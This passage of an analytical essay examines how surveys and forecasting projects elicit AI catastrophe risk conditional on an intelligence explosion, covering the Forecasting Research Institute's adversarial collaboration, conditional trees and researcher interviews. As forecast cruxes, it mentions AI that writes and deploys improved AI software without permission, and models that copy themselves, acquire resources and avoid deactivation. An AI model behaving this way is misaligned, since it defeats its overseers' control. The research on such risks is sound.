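Julia's answers are coherent, because 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%. Karim's answers contradict each other whatever chance he gives an explosion, since an overall probability must lie between the two conditional ones. Perhaps he was thinking of a rogue machine when he answered the conditional questions and remembered wars and engineered viruses when he answered the overall one. An overall answer of 12% would have been a milder mistake, because he could have reconciled it with his other answers by raising the chance of an explosion to 70%.

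Julia's answers show that she thinks an explosion would triple the danger, and that proof that no explosion will happen should lower her estimate from 9% to 5%. A correlation across respondents can't show how any one person's estimate depends on an explosion. A large survey would also measure the average effect fairly precisely. If the difference between each person's two conditional probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across respondents, a survey of 300 people would have a margin of error of about 2 points.

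Passing the check is only modest evidence of a considered opinion, because a respondent who sees all four questions on one page can calculate the overall answer from the other three. The overall question should therefore be on a separate page.

### Why the conditions are hard to answer

Some respondents will struggle to imagine a future without an explosion. That condition covers both a world where AI progress stops next year and one where it continues steadily for a century, and these differ a lot in danger. The check is weakest for the people who find this hardest, because someone who gives an explosion a 95% probability can put the risk without one at either 10% or 50%, and her overall probability changes by only two points.

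A condition can also imply other things that affect the answer. If a researcher assumes that an explosion will happen by 2040, she must also assume that AI will become very capable by then, which may worry her even if she thinks the feedback loop itself adds no risk. She could answer as if only the loop had changed, or she could take into account everything the assumption implies. A conditional probability ordinarily means the second, but only the first isolates the effect of the explosion.

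Tiny probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.1% and an explosion at 50%. Her P(D|E) can't be higher than 0.2%, so if she rounds it up to 1%, she contradicts herself by a factor of five. (The experiment with "1 in X" odds gives another reason to distrust small percentages.)

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for conditional estimates of AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

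The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The concerned group were eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Participants argued on an online forum, and each had a video call with somebody from the other group every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

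The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A prosperous world where people had permanently lost power to machines wouldn't count, although ESPAI's extinction wordings include it. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover.

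The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how politicians and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, not to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarize the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

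### How the project scored its questions

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions about the near future whose answers would change their estimates. They and the research team came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts. It also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions, some of which repeated earlier topics.

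For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers and the participant's overall forecast to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. This requires one fewer question but makes most inconsistencies undetectable, because the calculated answer always fits the others. A mistake is visible only when the result is impossible. For example, if someone puts the overall risk at 1%, the chance of the event at 10% and the risk given the event at 15%, the event alone accounts for 1.5%, so the calculated risk without it is negative. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent forecasts, 2% of the total, but Karim's kind of mistake could be much more common.

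One score, the *value of information*, measures how much a person expects to learn from a crux, as a share of what she would learn from being told whether the catastrophe will happen. Suppose she gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux event a 35% chance, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. That crux scores only about 2%, though she would presumably call it an important question.

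Another score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much closer a sceptic and a concerned participant would be, on average, once they knew the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs. The best crux resolving by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The pair with the median score were "Blake" and "Yael":

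| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the probability of such a finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an average of 21.7 points. The best short-term crux would therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average, mostly because Yael would become less worried if the evaluators found nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

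Part of this result comes from how the score works, so it doesn't prove that evidence hardly matters in this debate. A coherent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. By Yael's own probabilities, her average estimate after learning the answer is still 22.9%. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the alarming finding is less likely than she does, and the score uses a probability between theirs. An actual finding could matter much more. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, though the concerned group would still be far above that.

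### Cruxes close to takeoff speed

None of the cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues discuss in detail is about how quickly AI would go from human level to vastly superhuman, or whether AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, but three are closely related. The figures are group medians, and the two "catastrophe" columns cover the period up to 2100.

| Event | Group | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
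|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, an AI writes AI software that is better at writing AI software, unasked, and deploys it without permission | Concerned | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| | Sceptical | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| By 2030, the computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | Concerned | 15% | 32% | 23% |
| | Sceptical | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| By 2070, the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | Concerned | 43% | 26% | 20% |
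| | Sceptical | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

The question about AI writing AI describes the start of a feedback loop. All but one participant thought this would be a bad sign, and the other thought it would make no difference. Even if it happened, the median sceptic would put the probability of a catastrophe at only 0.21%, compared with 30% for the concerned group. The two sides therefore disagree about much more than whether AI will begin to improve itself.

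However, these numbers aren't estimates of P(D|E) and P(D|not E). An AI that behaves this way has both disobeyed people and improved its successor, so part of the worry may have nothing to do with speed. Any explosion after 2030 would also count as the event not happening, so the concerned group's 21% includes the danger from those later explosions.

Both groups tended to treat the hundredfold drop in computing power as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The question about this drop was one of the better ones for reducing disagreement between them, but the median pair's disagreement would still shrink by only about 1.4%.

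Participants split differently on economic growth. Ten thought that growth above 15% would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. In the concerned group, five saw more danger and six saw less. "Xander", one of the six, said that a year of such growth would mean people had built very powerful AI and survived it. A question about an explosion could easily have the same problem, because a respondent who must assume that progress stayed ten times faster for several years may also assume that someone was still alive to benefit from it.

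The discussions did cover takeoff speed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected the last few tasks, robotics and ordinary adoption to take a long time. "Stella", from the concerned group, wrote that smooth progress might avoid an existential catastrophe by default, because many AIs of similar ability would have reasons to keep each other in check. A person who fully accepted that argument would have a low P(D|not E).

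The table's 2030 figures also came from ten-minute forecasts, and more time could change them a lot. After ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When they spent about an hour on the question, it was 17%, slightly below their original estimate. The event now lowered their estimate instead of raising it, presumably because some participants expected people to respond to the warning.

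### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to build *conditional trees*, simplified networks of questions in which each event's probability depends on the events before it. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a forecasting website, 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled forecasters took part between May 2022 and October 2023.

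The method could separate the effect of an explosion from the other news it brings. Take a respondent who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will do nearly all AI research and, if it does, a 40% chance that progress will become ten times faster:

| Branch | Probability | Catastrophe in that branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the research and progress becomes ten times faster | 20% | 20% | 4% |
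| AI does the research but progress doesn't | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| AI never does the research | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| *All branches* | *100%* | | *8.5%* |

Four simple questions would record a risk of 20% with an explosion and 5.6% without one, so an explosion would appear to multiply the risk by about three and a half. The tree shows that once AI does the research, the tenfold acceleration only doubles the risk. The rest of the difference comes from learning that AI became capable enough to do the research. The tree also removes the ambiguity in ESPAI's argument question, because it has separate questions for the condition and for what follows from it.

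Every extra branch needs another estimate, though, and a respondent who can barely answer one conditional question may not do better with five.

### Interviews about automated research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers that each covered both an intelligence explosion and the dangers of automated AI research. The interviewers invited 182 people and spoke to 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

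The interviewers asked, "Some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion. Do you expect this dynamic?" Later they asked what risks automated AI research posed or amplified and how worrying those were compared with other AI risks, but they didn't ask for probabilities.

Of the 25 researchers, 20 identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contained doubts about explosive growth, for instance because computing power would run short. At least 11 researchers must therefore have both named automated research as a top risk and expressed doubts about an explosion.

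This overlap is more informative than ESPAI's published totals. It suggests that researchers can take the danger of automated AI research seriously without being confident of an explosion. Their worry may still depend on the possibility of one, because somebody who sees obstacles may consider an explosion fairly likely anyway, or may worry that she is wrong about the obstacles. The interviewers also defined automation very broadly, as AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, which AI can do without speeding up progress tenfold.

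The participants' reasons are closer to the arguments for a high P(D|E). In 18 transcripts, researchers said that automated research would amplify other AI risks ("It just speeds up other threat models", as one put it). In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six mentioned the concentration of power, including one who thought that the first company or country to automate research might gain permanent control over AI development. (The abstract lists power concentration among the concerns participants raised most often, which doesn't fit these counts.)

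Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Two participants dismissed recursive improvement, and a larger group, mostly academics, expressed little concern about the risks. This pattern suggests a link between the two beliefs, but only through another comparison between groups. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia to work there. Others pointed out that the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their AI can do.

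The sample isn't representative of AI researchers, and Field and colleagues don't claim that it is. They found participants through papers on the subject, relevant workshops, and personal contacts and recommendations. Ten of the 25 came through contacts and recommendations. The interviewers brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, before they asked about risks. One author, working alone, developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted some of the positions, so another team might count the doubters differently.

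### What each design costs

| Design | People | Time per person | Selection | Evidence about the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, argument question and "extremely bad" question | about 291 | about 15 minutes | Random part of a large sample of published researchers | Whether the answers go together across people |
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 | median 80 hours (sceptical) or 31 hours (concerned) | Chosen because they disagreed | Each person's risk with and without specific events |
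| Interviews by Field and colleagues | 25 | 40–60 minutes | Chosen for expertise and variety, partly through contacts | Reasons for worry and doubt, without probabilities |

If the medians are typical, the adversarial collaboration took about 1,200 hours of its participants' time, enough to fill in nearly 5,000 questionnaires of 15 minutes each. But it couldn't give a reliable average for the field, because the researchers had picked people only from opposite ends of the debate.

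Adding conditional questions to an existing survey is much easier than discussing them for eight weeks. Respondents would need only a few extra minutes, and random assignment could limit the questions to a few hundred people. But they would have to answer as quickly as the concerned group did when it gave 37% for something it later put at 17%. In an interview, the researcher can at least ask what a person imagines when told to assume that no explosion happens, such as a century of steady progress or the end of AI research.
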